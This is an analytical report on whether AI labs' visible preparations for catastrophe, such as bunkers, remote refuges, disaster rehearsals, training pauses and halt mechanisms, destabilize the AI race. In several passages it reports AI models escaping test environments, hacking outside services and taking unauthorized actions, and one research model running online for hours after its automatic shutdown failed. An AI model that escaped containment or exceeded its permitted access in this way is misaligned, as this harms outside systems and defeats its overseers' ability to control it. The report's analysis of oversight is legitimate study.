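# Do AI labs' visible preparations for catastrophe destabilize the AI race?

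## What counts as a visible preparation, and what it would mean to destabilize a race

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are racing to build AI systems that outperform people at most mental work. Some of the people building these systems think their work could cause a catastrophe, and outsiders have learned about some of their preparations for one. In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, promised his researchers that they would have a bunker before the company released such a system, which he expected governments everywhere to want (Hetzner and Ivanova, *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker*, 2025). In November 2026, OpenAI's public *Managing frontier AI risk* stated that the company can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

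The 35 seconds and the bunker are both visible preparations, which are measures outsiders can observe or read about for surviving, stopping or managing a catastrophe. OpenAI chose to publish the 35 seconds, while the bunker became public because people who had been in the room talked to an author. How rivals and governments interpret such preparations could matter a good deal. If they conclude that a lab is about to risk everyone's safety, a competitor might speed up to beat it, and a foreign government might interfere. But a competitor might feel free to slow down too if it sees that the lab is able and willing to stop. No study has tested which of these happens, so we have to infer the answer from evidence on related questions.

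### Whom a preparation protects

An insider shelter is a refuge, remote property or evacuation plan that protects a lab's own people but not the public. Apart from the bunker, the main reported case is Anthropic, where early employees discussed buying land in remote parts of the United States. *В Anthropic обсуждали убежище на случай ИИ-катастрофы* (2026), a summary of a Wall Street Journal report by the news site Vesti.az, stressed that the employees had discussed a plan, not completed a purchase. Such a shelter affects who would be hurt in a catastrophe but not how likely one is.

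A halt mechanism, which journalists often call a kill switch, is a technical and organizational means of stopping a model or a training run quickly. A pause is a longer stop, lasting days or weeks. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks. The month before, its models had broken out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). Stopping a dangerous model protects everyone it could harm, including people outside the lab. But the lab decides when to stop, and most outsiders have to rely on its word that the mechanism works.

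Some preparations assume that prevention has failed. In a day-after exercise, for example, a company rehearses how it would act after a major AI incident. The public gains more if the company rehearses warning hospitals and power companies than if it rehearses managing the press.

Finally, some measures protect the public directly and can help even when a lab's own controls have failed. Lehane (2026), writing on behalf of OpenAI as its chief global affairs officer, set out several in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. The company backed a California bill that would make gene-synthesis firms follow federal screening standards, which would put a physical obstacle in the way of anyone using AI to make a biological weapon. It also wanted frontier AI to help defenders strengthen critical systems before powerful means of attack spread, and it wanted labs to give prompt written notice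 to organizations whose protected systems a model breaks into.

A lab can do all of this at once, and some measures are hard to classify. For a rival, the important difference is who is protected. A working halt mechanism, unlike a cabin in the mountains, makes the rival's staff safer too.

### Who is watching

Rival labs read the same announcements as everyone else but can judge them better, because they know from their own budgets what two weeks without training costs. They can also learn from people who leave. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) described working in a junior job at Anthropic in 2022 and 2023, and hoped that former colleagues and people at other labs would fill in the rest.

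A lab's own government can compel disclosure. California, New York and Illinois have passed bills that require AI developers to adopt plans for reducing risk, and the Illinois bill adds a 72-hour deadline for reporting critical safety failures and a yearly outside audit, as CPO Magazine reported. Some of this information also reaches foreign regulators. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (2026) explains how the company's practices fit both California's law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. These rules don't cover bunkers, so officials learn far more about how a lab would stop a model than about where its staff would take shelter.

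Foreign governments without such rights can still learn about preparations from the press and their spies. The press is quick but unreliable. Four days after OpenAI published its 35-second figure, the figure appeared in a Japanese headline, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). By September 27, 2026, the story about Anthropic and remote land had reached Chinese readers in DoNews' *Anthropic员工秘密筹划AI失控避难预案* (2026), an automatically generated brief that presented old discussions as a plan now under way. Vendrov recalled an FBI agent telling an Anthropic staff meeting that several foreign intelligence agencies were probably already targeting the company. The Chinese or Russian government may therefore know about a plan that the public has never heard of.

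Foreign officials may also fail to separate the company from the country. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research finding that Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, by treating the private firm's abilities as an extension of American state power. An observer who thinks this way could take one scientist's remark about a bunker as a hint of national policy.

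The public sees the least, usually a headline and a few paragraphs. It can't speed up a lab of its own or sabotage a rival's, but its reactions matter because voters can push governments to act, and because employees and customers read the news too.

### What observers learn, and what the lab stands to lose

A preparation can affect a race by giving observers information about the lab or by changing the lab's incentives. Patell and Guest make a similar distinction between two ways a government can try to calm its adversaries. It can give them believable evidence about its aims, or it can change its own options so that it would no longer benefit from overpowering them.

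A visible preparation can give observers information. Someone who sees an insider shelter might conclude that the lab's people believe the danger is real, that they think it is close, or that they mean to continue regardless. Many AI researchers say openly that the danger is real, so a shelter adds little on that point. It could add more about timing, and most about willingness to continue despite the danger. But it may not show that willingness, since people also prepare for dangers they don't intend to risk causing.

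How far to trust such evidence depends on where it comes from. The political scientist Robert Jervis introduced a distinction between signals and indices. A signal is an act meant to tell others something about the actor's aims or beliefs. An index is evidence about an actor that observers trust because it seems hard to fake or because nobody aimed it at them. *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics* describes indices as "too costly or too integral to the actor's fundamental make-up to fake". A company's web page about halting models is a signal. A private promise to colleagues is closer to an index, and a suspicious rival may give it more weight than the web page. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, notes that not all signals about AI are intentional, and that officials can misread them when they lack the context to judge a technology.

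A costly signal is one that observers believe because an actor with other aims would not accept the cost of sending it. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two kinds. A sunk-cost signal is costly at once, whatever happens later. OpenAI's security work around its August pause fits, since OpenAI reported that meeting its new standards had brought great cost and delays to frontier research, and that time cannot be recovered. A hand-tying signal is costly only if the actor breaks its word. The safety policies that AI companies publish are the obvious example. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists, among the features these policies share, commitments to halt development if worrying capabilities emerge before the right safeguards are in place. A lab that carried on anyway would damage its reputation. These commitments bind labs only loosely,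 though, because METR also lists plans to update the policies periodically, and a lab can rewrite a commitment before it has to break it.

Shelters don't fit either description well. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) added a category of reducible costs, which an actor incurs up front but can partly recover by carrying out its threat. Patell and Guest take the example of civilian bomb shelters from Quek. Building them costs a government money now, but it gives evidence of the government's resolve and reduces its losses if war comes.

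Damage limitation means measures that reduce what an actor would lose if the worst happened. It can lead to moral hazard, which is taking more risk because insurance covers part of the loss or because the loss falls on others. If a lab's leaders value success at 10 and count a catastrophe as a loss of 90, they break even when the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent. If a refuge cuts their own loss to 40, they break even at 20 percent, even though the refuge does nothing for anyone outside it. The refuge has this effect only if the leaders believe it would save them, and it is far from obvious that a shelter would work against a superhuman AI.

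Rivals may fear this shift even where it has not happened. If a lab prepared a refuge purely out of caution, competitors without one would still have to wonder whether it had become more willing to risk their lives. This can create a security dilemma, in which steps one side takes for its own safety make the other side less safe. A preparation can also affect incentives and information separately. A secret refuge might change its owners' behavior without outsiders learning anything, while talk of a bunker that does not exist can alarm people even though it protects no one.

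### Alarm, reassurance or a shrug

OpenAI's decision to slow down in August 2026 drew different reactions. Futurism ran the news under an ominous headline, Harrison Dupré's *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs* (2026). Phil Wylie, a security consultant quoted by CPO Magazine, called the pause "a responsible response". The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* suggested that the slowdown might not survive commercial pressure. These reactions show that people can interpret the same facts differently, but they come from journalists and a consultant, so they are little evidence of what a rival lab or a defense ministry thought.

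The case for alarm is that AI developers know more than anyone about what they are building, so if they plan for disaster and keep going, an outsider may reasonably think that the danger is near and that the developers have accepted it. Patell and Guest argue that states that expect a rival to gain overwhelming power through AI may be tempted to attack preventively, or to develop their own AI recklessly to keep pace. Even thin evidence that a breakthrough is close, such as talk of a bunker, could add to a foreign government's fear that a rival will gain such power.

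The opposite argument is that the same caution reassures rivals. A lab that spends money on stopping its models, and then stops them, has shown that it will give up some speed for safety, so its rivals have less reason to think that slowing down means losing. Lehane's call for shared standards on when development should slow or stop depends on something like this reassurance, because no lab will keep to a standard if it expects the others to cheat.

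Perhaps visible preparations don't change what any of the important actors do. Rival labs have known about the danger for years. They watch each other's models, chips and revenue, and may treat a safety announcement as public relations and a bunker story as gossip. On this view, money and national ambition already drive the race, and a preparation adds so little that a search for its effects will find nothing. This is a serious possibility, and a study that looked only for alarm or comfort would miss it.

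A preparation's effect may differ by audience. The same pause could reassure a rival lab and alarm the public, while foreign intelligence officers note it and take no further action.

### What would count as destabilization

Destabilizing the race means making rivals speed up or cut safety work, or making governments more likely to seize, sabotage or strike a lab. Public alarm alone does not destabilize the race, and it slows the race if it leads people to press their government for rules that slow every lab. A lab that takes bigger risks because its staff have a refuge makes the world more dangerous immediately, but it destabilizes the race only once others react.

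The most convincing evidence would be a record of someone's reasons, such as a rival lab's internal message ordering an earlier training run because of what another lab has prepared, or a government paper that cites the preparation in arguing for sabotage. The next best would be a documented change of plan, such as a shortened safety test, that came soon after the news and had no better explanation. Timing alone is weak evidence because the leading labs release models so often that some launch will follow almost any announcement by chance. If a preparation reassured others, there should be signs of that too, such as a rival matching a pause or officials shelving plans to intervene. If decision-makers plainly knew of a preparation but never mentioned it in their papers, that is some evidence that it didn't affect their decisions.

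Such records are mostly unavailable, because labs don't publish their reasons for hurrying and intelligence agencies keep their assessments secret. Preparations also tend to coincide with other news. When OpenAI announced its August pause, it was also discussing models that had escaped and hacked five outside services, so a rival or government that reacted that week may have been reacting to the escape. With only a handful of leading labs, there are too few cases for such coincidences to average out.

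So the evidence is indirect, and each kind answers a different part of the question. The record of AI labs up to late 2026 shows what outsiders could see and what they did next, but seldom why they did it. The Cold War offers a longer record from civil defense, meaning government measures such as shelters and evacuation that protect the population in war. Historians can use it to check how one superpower interpreted the other's shelters. The comparison is imperfect because civil defense covered citizens rather than a company's staff, and because both sides already had the weapons they feared. Experiments can isolate cause and effect by changing only one feature of a signal or a protection, but the stakes are low and the participants have usually never run a laboratory or a ministry. Theories of signaling, deterrence and technology races can show when an effect is possible and which way it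 should point, but not how large it is or whether it has ever happened in AI.

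## Shelters, remote land and disaster rehearsals: what has been reported about AI labs and how it was read

Sam Altman's personal emergency supplies are the oldest of the reported preparations. In 2016, after co-founding OpenAI but before becoming its chief executive, he told The New Yorker, "I have guns, gold, potassium iodide, antibiotics, batteries, water". He also had gas masks, and land in Big Sur, on the California coast, that he could fly to. Futurism's *Just in Case*, which quotes the interview, presented these as a fallback for an AI apocalypse. The list points to more familiar disasters. Potassium iodide protects the thyroid gland from radioactive iodine and antibiotics treat infections, but neither would be much use against a hostile superintelligence. Altman described the supplies himself, so the account is reliable, but it is ten years old and involves no decision by OpenAI.

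Ilya Sutskever's 2023 promise of a bunker, by contrast, was a remark that OpenAI would build one before it released AGI, or artificial general intelligence, a system that reasons at least as well as people do. He added that nobody would have to go in. Karen Hao reported the exchange in her book *Empire of AI*, citing people who were present, and she interviewed some 90 current and former OpenAI employees for the book. Hetzner and Ivanova, who got no reply when they asked OpenAI and Sutskever about it outside office hours, mentioned no site, budget or building work. Sutskever left the company in 2024. The remark is fairly well attested, but there is no sign that it became a plan.

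Sutskever wanted the bunker to protect the scientists from governments. He thought AGI itself would provoke the kind of government seizure that would count as destabilizing the race, whether or not anyone built a shelter. Retellings tend to leave this out and describe a scientist hiding from the AI he was building. That version has some basis, since a researcher who heard the remark told Hao that Sutskever was among those who believed AGI would bring about "a rapture". But a foreign official who read only that version would not learn that the bunker was meant as protection from governments.

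The Anthropic reports concern individual employees. In late September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that early staff had considered remote land as a refuge if AI went wrong. The accounts that spread from that story identify no property and mention no price or company money. They also differ on how far the employees had got. Vesti.az reported only discussion, while The Korea Daily's *AI developers resigning* (2026) described staff "scouting remote properties" under a headline about tech workers buying bunkers. Its opening lines also confused the people looking for land with engineers who had resigned. DoNews' machine-written brief presented "There is no going back to normal" as the planners' creed, though The Korea Daily had reported it as a slogan on laptop stickers.

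According to the same DoNews brief, Anthropic replied that its more than 3,500 employees hold varied views and that such discussions are normal. The claim about varied views is believable. Vendrov recalled a 2022 lunch at which someone said that everyone worked there out of worry about human extinction, and a teammate answered that some of them just wanted to build cool things. Still, the reply reached readers through software that had garbled other details, and it neither confirms nor denies that anyone looked for land.

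Another scheme is often mentioned alongside these, although no AI lab proposed it. According to the Korea Daily, bankruptcy filings from 2023 revealed that foundations linked to the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX had discussed buying Nauru, a Pacific island nation, and building bunkers there in case a catastrophe killed between 50 and 99.99 percent of humanity. They never went ahead. The scheme's only connection to Anthropic is that FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had invested $500 million in the company. The range of deaths suggests that the planners had many possible disasters in mind.

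### Rehearsing for a public revolt

The day-after exercises are the only case here that is clearly company business. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026), published by Axios on October 9, reported that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through what would happen after a catastrophic AI event. They thought the most likely event was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. It might begin with AI agents escaping from a lab's internal tests, or with a criminal finding a new use for a model already on sale.

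OpenAI confirmed that it runs "preparedness exercises" on a range of scenarios, which it said "are not treated as inevitable". It did not say whether any of the exercises involve a revolt. Anthropic declined to comment. The claims about the political content of OpenAI's exercises, and everything reported about Anthropic, therefore rest on Curi's unnamed sources.

According to Curi, most of the work is political. The planners look for worst cases, but they concentrate on educating members of Congress. The executives believe no AI regulation can pass now, and they want to shape the laws politicians will turn to after a disaster. They assume Democrats would move fast to shut AI down but run into trouble because Congress understands the technology poorly, the economy depends heavily on building AI data centers, and anyone can already download capable models. Companies that prepare this way are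 protecting themselves from the public's reaction to a disaster. The public may benefit if Congress is better informed, but Curi did not describe any rehearsal for restoring people's water supply.

Many industry insiders also told Curi that they expect a major event within six to twelve months. Executives who believe that a disaster is close and that a crackdown will follow have a reason to get as far as they can before the crackdown. Nobody has reported a lab reasoning this way, but such a belief could speed up the race even if rivals never heard about the preparations it prompted.

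### What commentators made of it

By that evening, several American outlets had given the story their own emphasis. Political Wire's *AI Companies Plot ‘Day After’ Scenarios for Public Revolt* (2026) predicted that once Americans associated AI with collapsing infrastructure, no amount of preparation would save the companies from a breakup. Raw Story's *AI brass war-gaming political revolt after a ‘catastrophic’ event insiders call inevitable* (2026) described the exercises as a rehearsal for an uprising. Its headline had some basis, because Curi had reported that many top researchers and executives think a major incident is inevitable, but it did not fit easily with OpenAI's statement.

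Wilkins (2026) argued in *OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster* that the exercises showed executives were afraid of the public. He cited a Wall Street Journal poll in which 63 percent of American adults supported an immediate pause in AI development. He also connected the exercises to a September report that Anthropic was building a system to monitor anti-AI protest movements.

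These writers were mostly interested in what the exercises revealed about the companies' standing with voters. Karl Herbst, who writes a newsletter, drew conclusions about timing and intent, as a nervous rival might. In *The Clause That Can’t Fire*, Herbst (2026) wrote, "Not a hypothetical event. An expected one," and argued that the labs were more frightened than ever and that none of them could stop.

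The exercises give only weak support for this. Organizations rehearse for fires they don't expect, so the insiders' estimate of six to twelve months is much better evidence about timing than the rehearsal itself. The event the insiders expect also gives a rival no reason to panic about losing the race. A cyberattack that shut down banks next spring would be terrible, but it would not mean that the lab whose model caused it was about to win. A government worried about being overpowered needs to know when someone will build a decisive system, and Curi's report doesn't address that.

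Chinese readers got a harsher version the same day in *一边造AI，一边挖地堡，硅谷精英们在怕什么* (2026), roughly "Building AI while digging bunkers: what are Silicon Valley's elites afraid of?" Nie Feng wrote it for an account on the messaging app WeChat, and the business news site Huxiu ran it with a notice that the views were the author's own. Nie put Altman's old supplies and the Anthropic land story next to a recent interview in which, according to Reuters, Altman argued that society must tolerate some hacking, fraud and misuse in exchange for AI's benefits.

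Nie also pointed to Anthropic's safety policy, which the company rewrote in early 2026. Nie described the new version as requiring Anthropic to delay development only when it is well ahead and competitors won't soon catch up. Nie concluded that the labs will carry on regardless of what they fear, and that people who can afford private refuges have no right to decide how much risk everyone else takes.

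That is an unfriendly conclusion about the labs' intent, but Nie used it to challenge their legitimacy and did not urge Chinese companies to hurry or the Chinese state to intervene. Nie's argument that the labs are willing to continue also rested mostly on the rewritten policy, which is public and concerns the company's actual conduct, while the article's indignation came from the bunkers. One commentator's article is also poor evidence of what Chinese officials think.

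### A resignation with a disputed motive

Washington's suspicions are easiest to see in its response to an employee's public warning, rather than to any preparation for catastrophe. On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that AI developers sincerely think the technology may wipe out humanity before 2030. He added that executives chose their words carefully for the press but expressed fear in private. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. Fortune (2026) reported that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

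People immediately disagreed about why Coxon had resigned. A commentator at The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, found it bizarre that someone would leave so soon and so publicly, and concluded that he had joined Anthropic already meaning to quit. According to the Korea Daily's summary of the Wall Street Journal's reporting, some aides close to President Trump saw the resignation as part of a maneuver by effective altruists to bring in strict AI regulation. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with time and money, and many of its members see AI as a threat to human survival. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reported that a senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop".

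Coxon said he gave up money to leave Anthropic. He had been there for four months, and employees must stay for six before they own any of their shares. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said in Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). The loss was large, since the company was then seeking a valuation of $2 trillion, and it is good evidence against the theory that he was talking up the stock.

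Giving up the shares is much weaker evidence against the White House aides' theory, because a committed campaigner would do the same. Coxon was also open about wanting the government to step in. The Wall Street Journal's Amrith Ramkumar, in an interview carried by the public television station TPT, explained that Coxon had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, then decided that competition and the race with China prevented any company from developing AI safely. The aides were therefore right about the policy he wanted, but they also claimed that a movement had arranged his resignation, and the reports offer no evidence for that.

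Coxon told Ramkumar it was "kind of insane" that this work happens on the laptops of engineers in San Francisco "instead of a bunker in the desert", as the Manhattan Project did. He meant a secure site for dangerous work, almost the opposite of a refuge from its results. A headline writer or an intelligence analyst working from a translated summary could easily confuse the two.

The White House distrusted such warnings long before Coxon's post. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, had argued the previous year that the charity Open Philanthropy had paid for a worldwide publicity campaign about "Godlike" AI. As Fortune (2025) reported, his evidence was a poll in which 83 percent of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39 percent of Americans. By March 2026 he was complaining in Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) that lab leaders were "scaring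 the bejeezus out of the public". Officials who already believed this interpreted the resignation in the same way. They would probably also see a bunker or a disaster rehearsal as more theater, and be irritated by it or not react at all.

Critics on the left also suspect that the labs' warnings are partly a sales pitch. The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* set the warnings beside the record sums the labs were raising from investors. Axios had made a similar point in March, that talk of danger supports the idea that only a few companies can build AI safely. The labs find this suspicion hard to escape. Axios' *The AI twilight zone* (2026) compared an Anthropic employee, who watches AI improve all day and is sometimes spooked by it, with an ordinary manager who uses it for emails. Almost anything the companies tell the manager about the future sounds suspicious.

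The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander thinks these theories are plainly false. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) pointed out that today's lab leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote. He also cited a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent. This is a good answer to the charge that the labs invented the danger, although a sincere warning can still help them raise money. Shelters fit the marketing theory even less well than speeches do, because employees who talk among themselves about buying land aren't trying to reach investors.

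Another problem with the White House theory is that it treats Anthropic's critics and its friends in the safety movement as parts of one campaign. By late November, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) was describing a bitter split between the company and that movement. They could still have been cooperating in September, but the split makes a joint campaign less plausible.

### Whether the charge of hypocrisy holds

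The most common moral judgment on the shelters is Nie's complaint that insiders protect themselves while asking the public to accept the danger. It fits some cases better than others, and it fits Altman badly. He does ask the public to put up with some harm, but he named hacking, scams and misuse, and a gas mask would not protect him from hacking or scams. His supplies also predate ChatGPT by six years.

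The Anthropic employees reportedly did have AI in mind, but they have not asked anyone to accept a catastrophe, and their chief executive, Dario Amodei, was publicly arguing for slower development that same month. A critic can answer that someone who thinks AI may kill people and looks for somewhere remote to live is, just by helping to build AI, exposing others to a risk that they never agreed to, whatever that person believes about regulation. This charge seems too strong against any one employee, whose departure might change very little, but it is a serious one against the people who run the labs. Sutskever's promise comes closest to what Nie describes, since a leader of the company offered protection only to its staff, although the danger he named was governments.

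Defenders of the insiders reply that rich people in technology have been preparing for disaster for years, and Nie's own examples support this claim. The investor Peter Thiel bought 193 hectares near Wanaka, New Zealand, in 2015. Antonio García Martínez, a former Facebook product manager, bought woodland on an island and stocked it with generators, solar panels and ammunition. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta also develops AI, planned an underground shelter of about 465 square meters on his Hawaiian estate, according to planning documents that Wired examined. Reid Hoffman, another investor, estimated that more than half of the Silicon Valley billionaires he knew had made some preparation of this kind.

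If Hoffman is even roughly right about how common refuges are among technology billionaires, an outsider learns little about AI from the news that one of them owns one. Nie accepted that the earlier purchases had more to do with pandemics and social unrest, but argued that people in AI now prepare for something more specific and closer. That is fair for the Anthropic staff, if the reports are accurate, so the argument that refuges are common is weaker in their case. That argument also addresses only what a refuge reveals about its owner, and not how it affects the owner's behavior. Someone who bought a shelter for fear of a pandemic could still become bolder about AI if they thought it would also protect them in an AI disaster.

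### Rivals, legislators and the limits of press reaction

Eleven web and news searches, one of them in Chinese, found no executive, legislator or official who drew a conclusion about a lab's timing or intentions from these preparations, or who acted on them. The searches covered the land report, the Nauru idea and the day-after exercises. They did not target Congress, rival labs or Chinese officials specifically, so they are only weak evidence that nobody did either.

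In public, rival labs seemed more in agreement than alarmed in those weeks. The Next Web reported that senior scientists at both OpenAI and Anthropic backed Coxon's warning. On September 23, Altman and Amodei jointly urged the United Nations Security Council to support a US-led coalition that would set AI safety standards. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, refused, arguing that rapid progress was no reason to halt development or constrain it with new international rules. But the appeal came days before the land story and two weeks before Curi's, so neither the labs' cooperation nor the government's refusal could have been a response to those stories.

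The same problem of dates applies to the proposals in Congress. Curi mentioned Democratic proposals to ban superintelligence or pause advanced AI, and a bipartisan bill requiring a kill switch, but Axios had already covered the ban and the pause by mid-September. Legislators were clearly worried about AI, but escaped agents and hacked companies gave them enough reason to worry even without the story about cabins.

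Press reaction is a poor substitute for this missing record. The American articles about the day-after exercises all depend on Curi's article, so the four alarmed writers offer four opinions about the same information. Reporters also look for what will surprise a general reader, and executives at rival labs are hard to surprise on this subject. Curi's sources said the exercises took place at "Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies", so the rivals who might be alarmed by another lab's rehearsal were holding their own.

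If a lab decided to hurry, the decision would show up in its chip orders, testing schedules and release dates, which a journalist writing about bunkers has no particular reason to check.

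## Halt mechanisms and training pauses in 2026: what rivals and governments did next

Pauses are easier to study than shelters because the companies announced them and they have dates. In the second half of 2026 OpenAI stopped part of its training twice, took hours to stop one run that had gone wrong, and then published the design of a faster halt mechanism. If such steps change how rivals and governments behave, their next actions should show some sign of it.

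| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February | Anthropic weakens its commitment to pause development |
| July | OpenAI pauses some research runs after its models hack Hugging Face |
| August 7 | OpenAI slows work on Astra, an unreleased model |
| August 14 | Anthropic argues that its safeguards make a pause unnecessary |
| August 18 | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training |
| September 1 | Anthropic discloses partial pauses of its own; OpenAI sets out safeguards for releasing Astra |
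| September 20 | An OpenAI research model gets online and keeps running for hours after an alert |
| September 23 | Altman and Amodei appeal to the UN Security Council |
| September 25 | OpenAI announces a second pause, which it later dates from September 20 to October 1 |
| November | OpenAI describes a system that stops model output within 35 seconds of an order |

### What OpenAI stopped in August

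OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the first slowdown to the July hack of Hugging Face and to evidence about OpenAI's Astra model. Immediately after the hack, OpenAI paused research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities, the top level in the Preparedness Framework, its policy for rating dangerous abilities. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model at that level can, with the right tools, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported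 that the framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place.

The pause that followed was narrower than many headlines suggested. OpenAI said it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks, and only for the newest models it meant to release. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards. OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold after the two weeks, but Forlini reported that smaller training runs and product work continued. A rival could conclude that OpenAI had lost some time but was still developing models.

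The costs that OpenAI and outside experts estimated were modest. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring would need about 20 percent as much computing power as the model activity it checks. Experts thought that investigating the July hack of Hugging Face had used $4 million to $15 million of computing, according to Forlini. Those sums would be too small to convince a skeptical competitor, since OpenAI was reportedly preparing for a trillion-dollar stock market listing. The delay to research may have cost far more, but outsiders would struggle to measure it.

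OpenAI also had reasons to pause that were unrelated to reassuring rivals. Its framework called for a slowdown, and it was losing safety staff, including its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026) that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models (models that pursue goals their developers did not intend). He also thought that more researchers would have left without a pause. Neither motive makes the pause insincere, but together they make it harder for a rival to predict what OpenAI would do next time, particularly as the company was already rewriting the framework.

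Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, was more positive. She argued that pacing means labs giving themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than waiting for a fixed period. By that measure, even a short pause could have worked. But two weeks after announcing the pause, OpenAI was publicly describing the safeguards it would use when it released Astra, so a competitor hoping for a long delay would not have got one.

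### Anthropic's weaker promise and its own pauses

Anthropic once agreed to pause development if it discovered certain dangerous capabilities, but it softened that language in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Nie Feng says the new policy requires a delay only when Anthropic has a clear lead. If so, the promise is weakest in a close race, when rivals would most like to rely on it. Another lab's pause would also matter more, because it could leave Anthropic far enough ahead for its own promise to apply.

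Nothing suggests that OpenAI's August pause worked this way. Four days before OpenAI announced it, Anthropic published a 186-page report arguing that labs following its safeguards would not need to pause their most capable models. Axios noted that the two companies had reversed roles, since Anthropic had traditionally been more cautious in public.

On September 1, Anthropic disclosed that it had also paused some of its work. It had stopped outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and, briefly, its in-house tests. It had also shut down some of its riskier reinforcement learning settings for several weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Most of the training had resumed by the time of the disclosure. Anthropic told Axios that it used the time to set up real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the closed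 environments in which it tests models.

Anthropic probably wasn't matching OpenAI. Its pauses followed incidents it had disclosed in July, in which its own models had taken unauthorized actions, so they probably began before OpenAI announced anything. Anthropic was apparently pausing some training around the time it argued that no pause was necessary. The two are compatible if Anthropic meant that it didn't need to stop work on its best models altogether, but a rival that relied on the report alone would have thought Anthropic was carrying on as usual.

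OpenAI's announcement may still have affected what Anthropic chose to disclose. In *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, Nolan (2026) wrote that the two companies now seemed to be competing to look the most attentive to safety, while trying not to slow so much that customers would leave. If so, a visible pause can put pressure on rivals to show caution too, which would be stabilizing provided the caution was real. But Anthropic also had to explain its own incidents and had just agreed to an outside review by METR, so it might have published the same account without OpenAI's announcement.

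A third explanation is that both labs were responding to their employees. After the July incidents, more than 1,100 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build a way of slowing frontier AI if necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within hours. An X user known as Roon, widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, suggested that both pauses were a success for the letter, and added, "Next time let's do it proactively". The letter may have encouraged the companies to publicize their pauses, but its signatories were reacting to the incidents, which had already given both labs a strong reason to stop.

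Nolan described Anthropic as only the second leading lab to reveal a pause, which implies that Google, Meta, Elon Musk's xAI and the Chinese labs had not revealed one. Google and Meta had some of the same reasons to slow down, since Google DeepMind and Meta employees had signed the letter and Meta had just disclosed that one of its models had hacked an outside system during testing. They may have made changes without announcing them, or they may have decided that the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic didn't concern them. Their public silence is evidence against any large movement to match OpenAI, but it doesn't show that anyone used the pause to get ahead.

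### Why release dates are poor evidence

The release date of a rival's next model is ambiguous evidence of whether the rival used OpenAI's pause to get ahead. Companies reserve chips and plan large training runs months in advance, so a model released in September, a few weeks after OpenAI's announcement, was probably well under way before August 18. A late release is equally ambiguous, because a lab may be short of chips or have its own safety problem to fix.

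Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and made them meet set goals before returning to their old jobs. Nolan reported that the transfers had started in April, before both the hack of Hugging Face and OpenAI's pause. The news came out two weeks after the pause, so without the start date the transfers would look like a strong response to a rival.

There is no public evidence that a lab shortened its testing or brought forward a training run because of the pause, or that a competitor added testing in response.

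### The stop that took two and a half hours

Under a rule OpenAI set in August, it would alert its safety, security and research teams if its monitoring found a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If the teams couldn't establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, OpenAI expected them to pause the activity. Nolan described this as an automatic pause, but OpenAI's own text left the decision to people. An observer who relied on press reports could therefore have believed that the halt mechanism was more automatic than OpenAI had described.

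On September 20, a research model that was supposed to be offline got limited access to the internet. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The run continued for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, an automatic shutdown should have stopped the run but failed.

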